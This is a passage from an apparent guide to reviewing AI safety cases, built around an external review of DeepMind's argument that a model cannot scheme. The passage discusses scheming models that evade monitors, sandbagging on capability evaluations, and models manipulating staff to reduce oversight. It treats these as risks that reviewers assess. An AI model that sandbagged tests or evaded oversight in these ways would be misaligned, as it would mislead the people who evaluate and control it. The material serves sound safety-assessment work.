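The Lucent experiment also tested whether it helps to give each reader a particular kind of fault to look for. Some teams had only a general list of fault types, and others had a checklist of detailed questions. In the rest, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. Teams with scenarios found 38% of the known faults, and the other teams found 21%. In an earlier run with 48 graduate students, which Porter and Votta published with Victor Basili in 1995, the figures were 51% and 35%. The checklists did no better than the general list in either run.

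Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio independently repeated the experiment with the original researchers' materials in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997). They found no evidence that scenarios helped, which weakens the apparently strong case for specialisation, but they did confirm that meetings failed to raise the detection rate. They had some trouble applying the materials in a setting with a different culture and different skills, which may partly explain the different result.

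Specialised reading also leaves gaps. Porter and Votta estimated that even if reviewers applied the scenarios properly, they would address only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Workstreams have the same weakness, since a person who spends six weeks on the evaluations may never consider whether the top-level claim makes sense. This is a good reason to have everybody read the whole case before anybody specialises.

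### Estimating what everyone missed

The first lists can give a rough idea of how many concerns nobody noticed. Suppose one reader finds 12 concerns and another finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's concerns. If she is just as likely to find any other concern, then her 10 are about half of all the concerns in the case, and the total is about 20. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ concerns from the two readers and $m$ shared between them, the estimate is

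$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together the readers found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different concerns, so they missed an estimated 4. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers were applying it to inspections by the early 1990s.

The method assumes that the readers find things independently of each other. Reading separately stops them from copying each other, but people with similar training still tend to notice and miss the same things. Suppose the case has 30 concerns, 10 of them about how Google manages its staff. If both readers are machine-learning researchers who know nothing about staff management, they will find none of those 10. They could produce lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. They would conclude that they had missed 4 concerns when they had actually missed 14.

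The first reader found 12 of the 30 concerns and the second found 10. If they had been independent, they would have shared about $30 \times \tfrac{12}{30} \times \tfrac{10}{30} = 4$. Their similar training raised the overlap to 6, and a larger overlap always lowers the estimate of the total number of concerns.

Readers with very different training may share so few concerns that the estimate is too high. If an evaluation researcher and a safety engineer find 12 and 10 concerns but share only one, the formula gives 120, which is hard to believe. Mistaken doubts can also inflate the estimate. In the original example, with 6 shared concerns, if 3 of the first reader's unshared concerns and 2 of the second's turn out to be misreadings, the estimate falls from 20 to $9 \times 8 / 6 = 12$, with only one concern missed. The leader should therefore recalculate the estimate after triage. Even then,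 one more or one fewer shared concern makes a big difference when the lists are this short. With 5 shared concerns the original estimate would have been 24, and with 7 it would have been about 17.

When the readers have similar backgrounds, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason for another round of reading, preferably by someone with a different background, but a low one is a weak reason to stop.

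### Dividing the work

After the first read, the leader creates the workstreams. Barrett and colleagues list eight that a review can include, and say that the leader should match them to each member's background, expertise and interests. The table shows how this might look for an imaginary team of six: a leader, a safety engineer, an evaluation researcher, a machine-learning engineer, a governance specialist and a security specialist.

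| Workstream | Who does it | What it depends on | What it delivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with the safety case framework | Safety engineer | The text of the case | A list of undefined terms, missing parts and misused notation |
| Logic and underlying theory | Safety engineer and machine-learning engineer | The text of the case | Defeaters attached to particular steps |
| Model of the system | Machine-learning engineer and security specialist | Documents on the system and its setting | A diagram of the model, its tools, its safeguards and the people around it |
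| Cited literature and other supporting evidence | Governance specialist | The text and the works it cites | A note on what each source does and doesn't support |
| Weighing the evidence with confirmation theory | Evaluation researcher and governance specialist | Test designs, results and the exact meaning of each claim | A judgement of how strongly the evidence supports each claim |
| Alternative risk pathways | Everyone for ideas, then the security specialist | The model of the system | Routes to severe harm and the abilities each one requires |
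| Counter-cases | Leader and two others | Defeaters, risk pathways and judgements of the evidence | Structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion |
| Final list of defeaters | Leader | All the other workstreams and the first-read list | One list with the status of every doubt |

The first four workstreams can start as soon as the documents arrive. The others depend on earlier work, so if the model of the system is late, the risk pathways will be late too, and the people writing the counter-cases may have only a few days left. In a six-week review, the leader might ask for a rough model of the system by the end of the second week and the main risk pathways by the end of the fourth, because a rough version on time is more useful than a careful one in week five.

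Six people working one day a week for six weeks have only 36 working days between them, or four and a half days for each workstream, so the leader may need to drop some of the work. Barrett and colleagues say that the choice of steps should depend on the case, what the developer has supplied and how closely the reviewers and developer are working together.

### When two people should cover the same part

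A single reader misses many errors. A column in *Communications of the ACM* cites two estimates from software inspection, in which one inspector found 26% or 33% of the errors. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of finding any given error, $n$ readers will find $1 - 0.7^n$ of the errors, which is 51% for two readers, 66% for three and 76% for four. Real readers tend to find the same errors more often than this assumes, so each extra reader adds less. The column also describes a study in which four inspectors were no more effective than two.

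A team with 36 working days can't review everything twice. Two people should cover a part of the case if an error there could change the verdict, or if reviewing it depends heavily on personal judgement. In DeepMind's safety case, two people should review the claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth, which meets the first condition, and how much the sixteen evaluations prove, which meets both. One person is usually enough to check whether the case follows its notation, because a colleague can quickly confirm each fault they find.

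The DeepMind team assigned two people to the logic of the argument and two to weighing the evidence. The two working on the logic each analysed one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. This takes less time than having both people analyse both branches, but a critic who starts from a colleague's analysis may accept the colleague's view of what matters and miss the same things. Both people should separately analyse the few claims on which the whole case depends before comparing results. Barrett and colleagues also recommend individual assessment followed by group discussion for risk pathways, criticality and the weighing of evidence.

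### Keeping track of every doubt

The doubt about monitoring in DeepMind's case shows how easily a good point can get lost. It is partly about the logic of the argument, partly about the system and partly about risk pathways, so each of three workstreams could reasonably have expected another to deal with it. Whether or not this happened in this review, the remedy is to give every doubt one named owner, even when several people contribute to the answer. A doubt that doesn't fit any workstream belongs to the leader until someone else takes it.

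The merged list from the first read can serve as the record. Each entry needs a number, the original wording, the person who raised it, the owner and a status. An owner who wants to close a doubt should write down the reason and show it to the person who raised it. If the two still disagree, the doubt stays open, and the record should include both views. This guards against the kind of loss Porter and Votta measured, where a fault someone had written down disappeared during a meeting.

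The team should also go back to the list while it still has time to act on what it finds. The DeepMind reviewers did this at the end of the project, when they had no time left to develop the four points. In a six-week review, the leader could do it at the end of the third week and move people to any important doubt that nobody has started on. The final list should mark any doubts that are still untouched as unexamined, so that nobody assumes the team checked them and found nothing wrong.

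## Checking scope, structure and logic

After the leader has assigned the doubts from the first read, reviewers can begin the structured checks with scope, because they can't tell whether an argument supports a claim until they know what the claim covers. They check structure next, because they have to see which statements support which before they can check the logic of any single step. These three checks need little more than the text of the safety case. The team should leave the bigger question of whether the evidence supports the premises until the argument is clear.

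### Scope

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, lists the information a safety case should give its readers, including the system's boundary, the standard the system has to meet and why, how people will use it, any known deficiencies, and the limits within which the case holds. Barrett and colleagues looked for much the same information in DeepMind's case and found most of it missing or unclear, as they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

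Barrett and colleagues found the case's scope unclear, as well as its purpose. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has three risk categories: misuse by people, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment. The scheming case belongs under misalignment, but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether it also covered people misusing a model that is scheming, or harm from honest mistakes. If each of a company's safety cases covers only one category, a harm with two causes may not be covered by any of them. Reviewers should therefore look for risks that none of the cases covers.

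DeepMind claims the absence of "severe harm". Its paper gives examples, such as cyberattacks and a model spreading copies of itself, but no threshold. In a separate paper on safety, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact line to society. This would exclude a fatal self-driving car crash and include the permanent destruction of humanity, but it leaves many cases in between unresolved. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

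Reviewers who set the threshold for severe harm partly determine the result of the review. For example, Barrett and colleagues cite against DeepMind's case a faulty software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. That loss is less than half of their own financial threshold, so it doesn't meet their definition of severe harm, though it would if the threshold were $100 million.

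The wording of the top-level claim was more of a problem. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the abstract uses the weaker "almost certainly incapable". The text also repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm through scheming, while the diagram does not. Read literally, the claim in the diagram also covers a model that has learned the wrong goal and does harm openly, or many copies of a model failing in the same way at once.

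Barrett and colleagues understood this breadth to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That position is coherent, but it requires oversight to stop much more than scheming, while all sixteen evaluations are about stealth or situational awareness.

The reviewers then had to work out what "the model" meant. They drew a system with eleven components in four layers: the people who set tasks and approve outputs; the software that assembles prompts, stores memory and runs the model as an agent; the language model itself; and the permissions, monitors, logs and tools around it. They write in one place that DeepMind's evaluations test "only" the language model, and in another that they "mainly" do. "Only" is too strong, since most of the situational awareness evaluations ran the model as an agent on a Linux machine.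 Still, an agent in a test environment lacks the memory, permissions and colleagues it would have in deployment.

The setting was just as unclear. If "internal deployment" means all of Google, the model is used at a company with about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users. Even if only DeepMind's staff use it, the reviewers would need to know how well Google's security separates DeepMind from the rest of the company.

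The last part of the scope check is how long the case holds. DeepMind's limit of about four months isn't tied to anything measurable. During those months the company is trying to make its models better at planning, working out what people believe and understanding their own setting, because these abilities make products more useful. The same abilities also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to name the events that would end it early, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a wider group of users.

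A good way to finish the scope check is to rewrite the top-level claim with the gaps filled in. With invented details, DeepMind's might become:

- Until 1 September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a coding assistant by DeepMind's research staff, with the listed tools and under the listed oversight, will not through scheming cause more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

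The team can send this to the developer and ask whether it is what the developer meant. If the developer wants a broader claim, the reviewers know to look for arguments that support the added scope.

### Structure

Barrett and colleagues list seven ways in which DeepMind's case departs from the guidance for claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). One concerns side-warrants, the statements of why an argument step is justified. For each fault in notation, the reviewers should write down what it prevents a reader from judging, because otherwise it can look like a matter of tidiness.

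| Fault | In DeepMind's case | What a reader can't judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete top-level claim | "Model X" and "deployment Y" are placeholders | Whether the conclusion applies to the system in question |
| Diagram and text differ | "Could not" in one, "almost certainly incapable" in the other | What DeepMind concludes, and how confidently |
| Either-or argument | The model lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness | Which absence DeepMind relies on |
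| Undefined terms | "Severe harm", "top human-level stealth", "basic situational awareness" | Whether a given accident or test result counts against the case |
| Missing side-warrants | Argument steps have no stated justification | Whether the subclaims are enough or another one is missing |
| Unresolved defeaters | DeepMind lists doubts but does not assess the risk from each | How much risk remains, and why it is acceptable |
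| No argument from evidence to claim | Evidence sits directly under the claims | Why the evidence supports the claim |

The missing link between evidence and claims is probably the most serious of these. Claim C1.2.1.1 in DeepMind's diagram is that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth a model would need to scheme in the real world. DeepMind attaches the evaluations directly to this claim, but a test's results can't show that the test is relevant, which was also the problem with the pill trial. DeepMind would need a separate argument about what real scheming involves and how closely the tasks match it.

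The CAE guidance discourages either-or arguments because a reader often needs both halves to be confident in the conclusion. This is good advice, but an either-or argument can be logically valid, so a reviewer would be wrong to report it as a logical error. The report should also separate faults that the developer can fix by redrawing a diagram from those that need new analysis or tests. Otherwise a reader may not know whether the fixes will take an afternoon or six months.

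### Logic

DeepMind's necessity premise is that severe harm ($H$) requires both top human-level stealth ($T$) and situational awareness ($A$), and its inability premise is that the model lacks at least one of them. To see why the conclusion follows, suppose that both premises are true and the model causes severe harm anyway. Then by the necessity premise it has both abilities, and by the inability premise it lacks one of them. That is a contradiction, so the model can't cause severe harm. In symbols, lacking at least one ability is the same as not having both:

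$$\neg T \vee \neg A \;\equiv\; \neg (T \wedge A), \qquad \text{and } H \rightarrow (T \wedge A) \text{ then gives } \neg H.$$

The argument is therefore logically valid, as long as every letter keeps its meaning. The scope check gives a reason to worry about $H$. In the text, DeepMind defends the necessity premise for severe harm via scheming, which we can call $H_s$. The argument then shows only that the model can't cause $H_s$. To reach the broader claim in the diagram, DeepMind would also need the premise

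$$H \rightarrow H_s,$$

which means that any severe harm the model caused would come through scheming. Barrett and colleagues reach much the same point without the symbols, and recommend that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes to harm.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives a test for any step of this kind. The reviewer imagines a situation in which the claim is false and checks that at least one subclaim rules it out. If none does, the step is invalid. Otherwise, the reviewer can then ask whether the subclaim that rules out the situation is true.

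Suppose a very stealthy model has no situational awareness, but a user's prompt happens to contain passwords and a map of the company's network, and the model uses them to cause severe harm. The necessity premise rules this out because the model lacks one of the two abilities. The step still holds, but the necessity premise now looks doubtful, since severe harm may not require situational awareness if a prompt can supply the information. Barrett and colleagues label this defeater D1.1-1.

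Defeater D1.1-2 is about a model that has situational awareness but not stealth. Such a model might manipulate employees into reducing oversight, or do harm openly because the people around it agree with its actions. If a model could cause severe harm in either way, the necessity premise is false, and the argument is unsound even though it is still logically valid.

Rushby calls an argument sound when it is logically valid and the evidence for each of its lowest-level claims is strong enough to treat that claim as a settled fact. This is a practical substitute for requiring true premises, since reviewers cannot directly check whether a premise is true.

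The two defeaters are less decisive than they first appear. DeepMind's definition of situational awareness includes knowing facts about the setting, so a model that reads a map of the network in its prompt arguably gains some of the awareness it lacked. On that reading, the necessity premise still holds, but the inability premise is in doubt, because tests that leave out such information can't show what the model would know in deployment. A model that manipulates employees may have to hide its reasons, which is a form of stealth. A model that does harm openly isn't scheming, so it counts against the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower one in the text. Still, DeepMind doesn't define situational awareness or stealth precisely enough to settle these points, and the developer has the burden of proof.

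### Why the reviewers asked for both absences

Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind replace "or" with "and", and show that the model lacks both abilities. The argument would then be

$$H \rightarrow (T \vee A), \qquad \neg T \wedge \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

This argument is also logically valid. Its necessity premise is easier to believe, because it says only that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities. A dangerous model with only stealth or only awareness would no longer refute it. The repair is incomplete, though, because some of the risk pathways the reviewers worked out need neither ability.

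Even a reader who accepts DeepMind's original necessity premise has another reason to want both abilities to be absent. If the model lacks both, the case can still hold despite a mistake about one of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether mistakes about the two abilities would happen together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claims about stealth and situational awareness each have a 10% chance of being wrong. DeepMind's inability premise is false only if both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. But if either claim can be wrong only because the model was sandbagging on all the evaluations, then both are wrong together, and the chance is 10%, the same as with only one set of tests.

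The truth is probably between the two, but a shared cause can account for most of the risk even when it isn't the only cause. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, with 8 percentage points from sandbagging and 2 from separate faults, the chance that both are wrong is still about 8%. DeepMind itself raised sandbagging as a doubt about both sets of evaluations, so a reviewer would find it hard to defend the 1% figure.

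Changing "or" to "and" makes the necessity premise more believable but the inability premise less so, because the inability premise now fails if either claim is wrong. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance of that failure is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. Suppose reviewers give DeepMind's original necessity premise a 60% chance of being true and the weaker one 90%. With independent errors throughout, the chance that both premises hold is $0.6 \times 0.99 \approx 59\%$ in the original argument and $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 73\%$ in the revised one. If they gave the original necessity premise 80%, the original argument would be stronger, at 79%. The recommendation to change the wording therefore depends on how much the reviewers doubt the original necessity premise.

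### Recording the defeaters

The two people who checked the logic took a branch each and then criticised each other's work, so neither was clearly responsible for the step that joins the branches. Rushby points out that reviewers can check a large argument one step at a time only if each subclaim means the same thing where the authors establish it and where they use it. In DeepMind's safety case, the shift between "basic" and "sufficient" situational awareness happens where the branches meet. The leader should assign the joining step to a named person.

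Barrett and colleagues label each defeater by the node of the diagram that it challenges. For example, D1.1.1.2-1 is the first defeater on claim C1.1.1.2, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They also note whether DeepMind had already raised the point and, where they could see one, a way to resolve it. The developer can then look up any claim and find every defeater the reviewers raised against it.

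The labels also show where the doubts fall. Of the 20 published defeaters, one is on the top-level claim, eleven are on the necessity branch and eight are on the inability branch. DeepMind had already raised ten of them, all on claims lower down in the diagram. The four defeaters on the top-level claim and on C1.1 were all new, which is some of the better evidence that the outside reviewers added something. DeepMind had openly acknowledged the weaknesses of its tests and of its comparison with human employees, but it had not questioned whether the argument as a whole had the right scope.

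Labelling defeaters by node has some drawbacks. D1.1-1 and D1.1-2 challenge the necessity branch, but the recommended fix is to change the "or" in the inability branch, so an entry should record both where the doubt arises and where the fix belongs. Sandbagging appears twice, once for each set of evaluations, and a reader who saw only one entry would miss that it threatens both. The list also has a D1.2.2-2 but no D1.2.2-1, with no explanation. A team that withdraws a defeater should keep its number in the list and note why it was withdrawn.

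In a list like this, one unanswered defeater on C1.1 should count for more than a dozen good answers about small faults in the tests. Some researchers have proposed measuring confidence in a case by the share of defeaters it withstands, but Rushby objects that anyone can raise this share by listing many similar doubts that are easy to answer.

### Other ways to order the checks

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer, proposed a review in four steps, which the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has adopted. GSN is another way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe the steps in this order:

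1. Argument comprehension: find the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
2. Well-formedness: look for circular arguments, claims without support and evidence without a clear role.
3. Expressive sufficiency: check that the wording and the accompanying documents are complete and unambiguous.
4. Argument criticism and defeat: decide whether the premises are enough for the conclusion, and look for defeaters.

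Each step is harder than the last and needs more knowledge of the field. In DeepMind's safety case, a reviewer would probably notice the undefined "severe harm" at the expressive sufficiency step and reach D1.1-1 at the criticism and defeat step. It is a good idea to check scope first, because Kelly has no separate step for it and a team could spend days on the diagram before noticing that its top-level claim is wider than the text.

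Kelly's method is most useful when the argument is hard to find. Yu and colleagues cite a safety case for air traffic control that ran to more than 500 pages and referred to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly warns that reviewers who have to dig an argument out of such material may comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning. DeepMind's reviewers avoided most of that work because they had its diagram of the argument.

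Rushby has a stricter standard for the logic, which is that the truth of the subclaims should guarantee the claim at every reasoning step, so that all the doubt is about the evidence. If the subclaims only suggest the claim, something that would close the gap is missing. Authors would add it if they knew what it was, and without knowing that, they can't say how big the gap is.

Almost every general statement about the world has exceptions, and nobody can list them all. For example, the length of a metal bar changes in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases part of the bar or somebody is hammering one end flat. Rushby accepts this objection, but he thinks reviewers can challenge a definite statement with its assumptions spelled out, but not a hedged one.

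Rushby's standard seems right for a review. By that standard, DeepMind's "could not" is better than "almost certainly incapable", provided that DeepMind states the assumptions behind it and gives its uncertainty about the evidence separately. But a board member may see "could not" in the diagram and never read the assumptions.

### Can a language model do these checks?

Some of this work is tedious, and language models might help with it. Yu and colleagues gave four models the text of four assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and asked for a review under each of Kelly's four steps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study used three styles of prompt: a plain request, one with step-by-step instructions, and one with both instructions and an example review. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

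Two of the researchers rated a sample separately and agreed on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With the plain request, average scores ranged from 2.92 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.59 for GPT-4o. With instructions and an example, they ranged from 1.95 for DeepSeek-R1 to 2.53 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The models were generally best at finding structural faults. One case, for a pain-relief pump, used the label G3 for two different claims, only the second of which had support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that neither had support. In one run, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in the same case. Yet all four models sometimes missed duplicates and unsupported claims, which a careful person would find. They were least useful, or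 tied for least useful, at judging whether the wording was complete, partly because they raised issues about documents they had not been given.

The models also scored the assurance cases themselves, and they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a team would learn little from asking one model for an overall score.

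These ratings are one person's judgement of how good the reviews were. There was no agreed list of faults to compare with, so the ratings don't show what share of the real faults the models found. The models also came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Even with better models, somebody still has to decide which of the objections they generate are worth pursuing. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 model-generated defeaters, which challenged assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified what was wrong, where, and why.

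The experts did not agree much. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. They agreed most on "where", at 0.44, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues saw this as a reason to automate the assessment, and trained classifiers on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. The classifiers did fairly well, averaging 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But a classifier that learns from two people's shared opinions can at best reproduce those opinions. It may be more consistent than a person and still be wrong about which defeaters matter.

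For now, it makes sense to use a language model after the team has finished its first reads, to search the text for duplicated labels, undefined terms and unsupported claims. People can check these findings in minutes. The leader can add any further doubts from the model to the merged list, mark their origin, and assign each one an owner, as with the other items. The team should avoid using a model from the developer whose case it is reviewing, because it could end up relying on Gemini, for example, to find flaws in an argument that Gemini can't scheme.

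### A research paper or a deployment case?

DeepMind could object that its reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. Researchers often publish a sketch of an argument so that others can improve it, and a sketch may reasonably leave "model X" and "deployment Y" unspecified. Nobody expects a research paper to include a hazard log or name the teams that will use the model. Barrett and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

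The objection answers only some of the findings. If the paper was just research, the placeholders, the missing description of the setting, and the lack of a formal decision to accept the remaining risks are harmless. But a research paper should still define its main terms, make the same claim in its diagram as in its text, and explain why its tests are relevant to its conclusion. D1.1-1 and D1.1-2 apply equally to a research argument, because the paper's purpose doesn't affect whether the necessity premise is true.

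Reviewers who can't find out what a safety case was for should state which standard each finding depends on. The developer can then answer "this was only research" to the findings where that is a valid reply, but must address the rest. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the paper, so readers of the card would naturally take the paper as support for releasing the model. A developer that wants readers to treat a safety case as a sketch should say so in both the model card and the paper.

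## Weighing the evidence and the risks the case leaves out

Once the team understands the argument, it can assess how well the evidence supports each premise by asking whether the evidence would be more likely if the premise were true than if it were false. The manufacturer of the pill bottle would expect fifty failures if young children can't open the cap, but also if the children were too bored to try, so the trial supports that claim less than it first seems to.

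Write $C$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is in the two cases:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the logarithm of this ratio as one of several confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly evidence supports a claim. The logarithmic measure comes from Good and Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War.

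Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness fails a task with probability 0.9, and a model with it fails with probability 0.3. If the model being reviewed fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.9 / 0.3 = 3$. A reviewer who started at even odds should multiply them by this ratio to get 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the model lacks situational awareness.

The ratio measures how much the evidence adds, which can differ greatly from how probable the claim is afterward. A reviewer who was 95% sure before a worthless test will still be 95% sure after it. Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a disease that 1% of people have, and a test that detects every case but is also positive for 10% of healthy people. The ratio is 10, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease.

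### Nine tasks that test one behaviour

DeepMind ran eleven situational awareness evaluations. If each failure had a ratio of 3 and the failures were independent, eleven failures would have a combined ratio of $3^{11} = 177{,}147$, while three would have a combined ratio of only $3^3 = 27$.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that nine of the eleven tasks test much the same thing: whether the model notices that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. With the invented numbers, that reduces the ratio from 177,147 to 27.

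The lower figure is a little too low, because it counts nine failures as one. A model might fail a single task by bad luck, but nine failures are unlikely to be bad luck alone. They could still share a cause, such as the model being poor at using the tools on a Linux machine.

Bloomfield and Rushby show when a second piece of evidence adds most to a first. If the first is $F$ and the second is $S$, the second multiplies the probability of the claim by

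$$\frac{P(S \mid F, C)}{P(S \mid F)}.$$

This factor is largest when $S$ would be unlikely given $F$ alone but likely if the claim were also true. Suppose a model has already failed eight times on configuration files. If the probability of a ninth failure is 98% given the first eight, and 99% if the model also lacks situational awareness, then a ninth failure raises the probability of that claim by a factor of only about 1.01. A failure on a very different task could raise it much more.

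Sandbagging is a worse problem than overlap. If a capable model would deliberately fail as often as an incapable one, the ratio for each task is $0.9 / 0.9 = 1$, and no number of failures helps. Even a moderate suspicion does a lot of damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would sandbag on the whole set of tasks. Then the ratio for $n$ independent failures is

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9 / 3^n},$$

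which is 7.5 for three failures and just under 10 for eleven. Under these assumptions, DeepMind would gain fairly little by replacing its overlapping tasks with eleven truly different ones unless it also did something about sandbagging.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using calculations like these for "what if" experiments that sharpen a reviewer's judgement. They advise against making any particular score a rigid test of whether the evidence is good enough.

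### From the test to the deployment

The two reviewers who weighed DeepMind's evidence applied three tests to each set of evaluations. Proxy validity is whether the tasks reasonably measure the ability in question. Benchmark performance is whether the results firmly show that the model does badly on those tasks. Transfer is how far the results support the claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment. The reviewers rated the support on a five-step scale: strong, moderate, weak, mixed or neutral, and disconfirming.

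| Test | Stealth | Situational awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer to deployment | Weak | Weak |

Most of the support on stealth came from two of the five evaluations, which tested covering up traces and getting prohibited content past a monitor. A third required a long strategy of breaking rules, but a model could fail it through poor planning. The other two depended partly on persuasion or on how rushed the human participants were. The DeepMind reviewers say in one place that the results of these last two barely favour either side, and in another that they are weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The first reading puts the ratio at about 1 and the second puts it below 1, and a report should use only one of them.

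The weak ratings for transfer come from the gap between what Bloomfield and Rushby call "something measured" and "something useful". They illustrate it with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Because the sample included only planes that had survived, the low figure for engines suggested that planes hit there often didn't come back, so the engines needed extra armour more than the fuselage did.

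In DeepMind's safety case, the measured claim is that the model fails these tasks, and the useful claim is that it lacks the situational awareness it would need in deployment. Most of the tasks ran in a single session, so they would miss, for example, awareness that builds up over several sessions through stored memory. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how well it supports the useful claim, which makes a big difference to the result here.

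The reviewers published no numerical ratios because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tasks measured. The exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they say its outputs "were not directly useful" and recommend it only if time permits.

That assessment of the ratings is fair, since "weak confirmation" doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The explanations behind the ratings are more useful. If a model might have failed because it used tools badly, for example, the developer can test its tool use separately. A team with little time could skip the ratings and, for each important result, write down the best explanation that would mean the claim is false.

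### Checking the cited sources

A safety case also relies on other people's work, and a citation can provide less support than it appears to. DeepMind cites two works to show that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that one, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, links situational awareness to deception. DeepMind's citation omits that the paper also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its reward.

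DeepMind cites three more papers to describe a disagreement about the level and type of awareness required. Two of them mainly measure situational awareness and don't identify a level at which it becomes dangerous, and the third only partly supports DeepMind's threshold. It would be unfair to count them as failed evidence that awareness is necessary, because DeepMind doesn't cite them to prove that.

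The evidence has a bigger gap for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram labels this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph with the analogy to employees. Someone who saw only the diagram would think the claim was backed by a body of analysis.

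For each citation that supports an important claim, the person checking should write down:

1. the exact claim that the case uses the source to support;
2. the passage in the source that comes closest to it;
3. whether that passage supports the claim, supports only a weaker one, or is about something else;
4. anything in the source that counts against the claim.

Reviewers should check their own sources in the same way. The DeepMind reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to show that severe harm can happen under ordinary oversight. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and they put the losses at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. But according to the headline of the article they cite, the outage could cost the UK economy "up to £2.3bn", so they have turned the top of an estimate into something more like a minimum.

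The CrowdStrike outage is still a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind's diagram states it, since people working under ordinary oversight caused enormous disruption. It shows that a harmful change can get through review, but it is weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to get such a change past a reviewer.

### Modelling the system

So far, the reviewers have judged evidence that the developer chose to present. To find risks that the case leaves out, they need a model of the whole system, meaning a simplified description of its parts and how they affect each other. In the pill bottle example, the manufacturer's case covers the shelf and the cap but leaves out the kitchen chair, which a child could climb to reach the shelf. A drawing of the whole kitchen would include the chair.

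The reviewers' eleven-component model for DeepMind's case separates the person who sets the tasks from the person who reviews the results. The reviewers also think such a model should identify who can block an action or shut the system down. If one employee does all of these jobs and is tired, several safeguards can fail at once.

Besides listing components, the reviewers want the model of the system to show where knowledge about the deployment comes from, where goals originate and change, where planning happens, and how people and technical controls can intervene. For example, a language model may know from its training how AI companies usually test their models, and it may learn about this particular company from its prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory. A test that starts with an empty memory and a bare prompt reveals little about what the language model could learn about the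 company during deployment.

A team that has to build its model from public information should mark each component as documented or assumed, so that the developer can quickly correct any mistakes.

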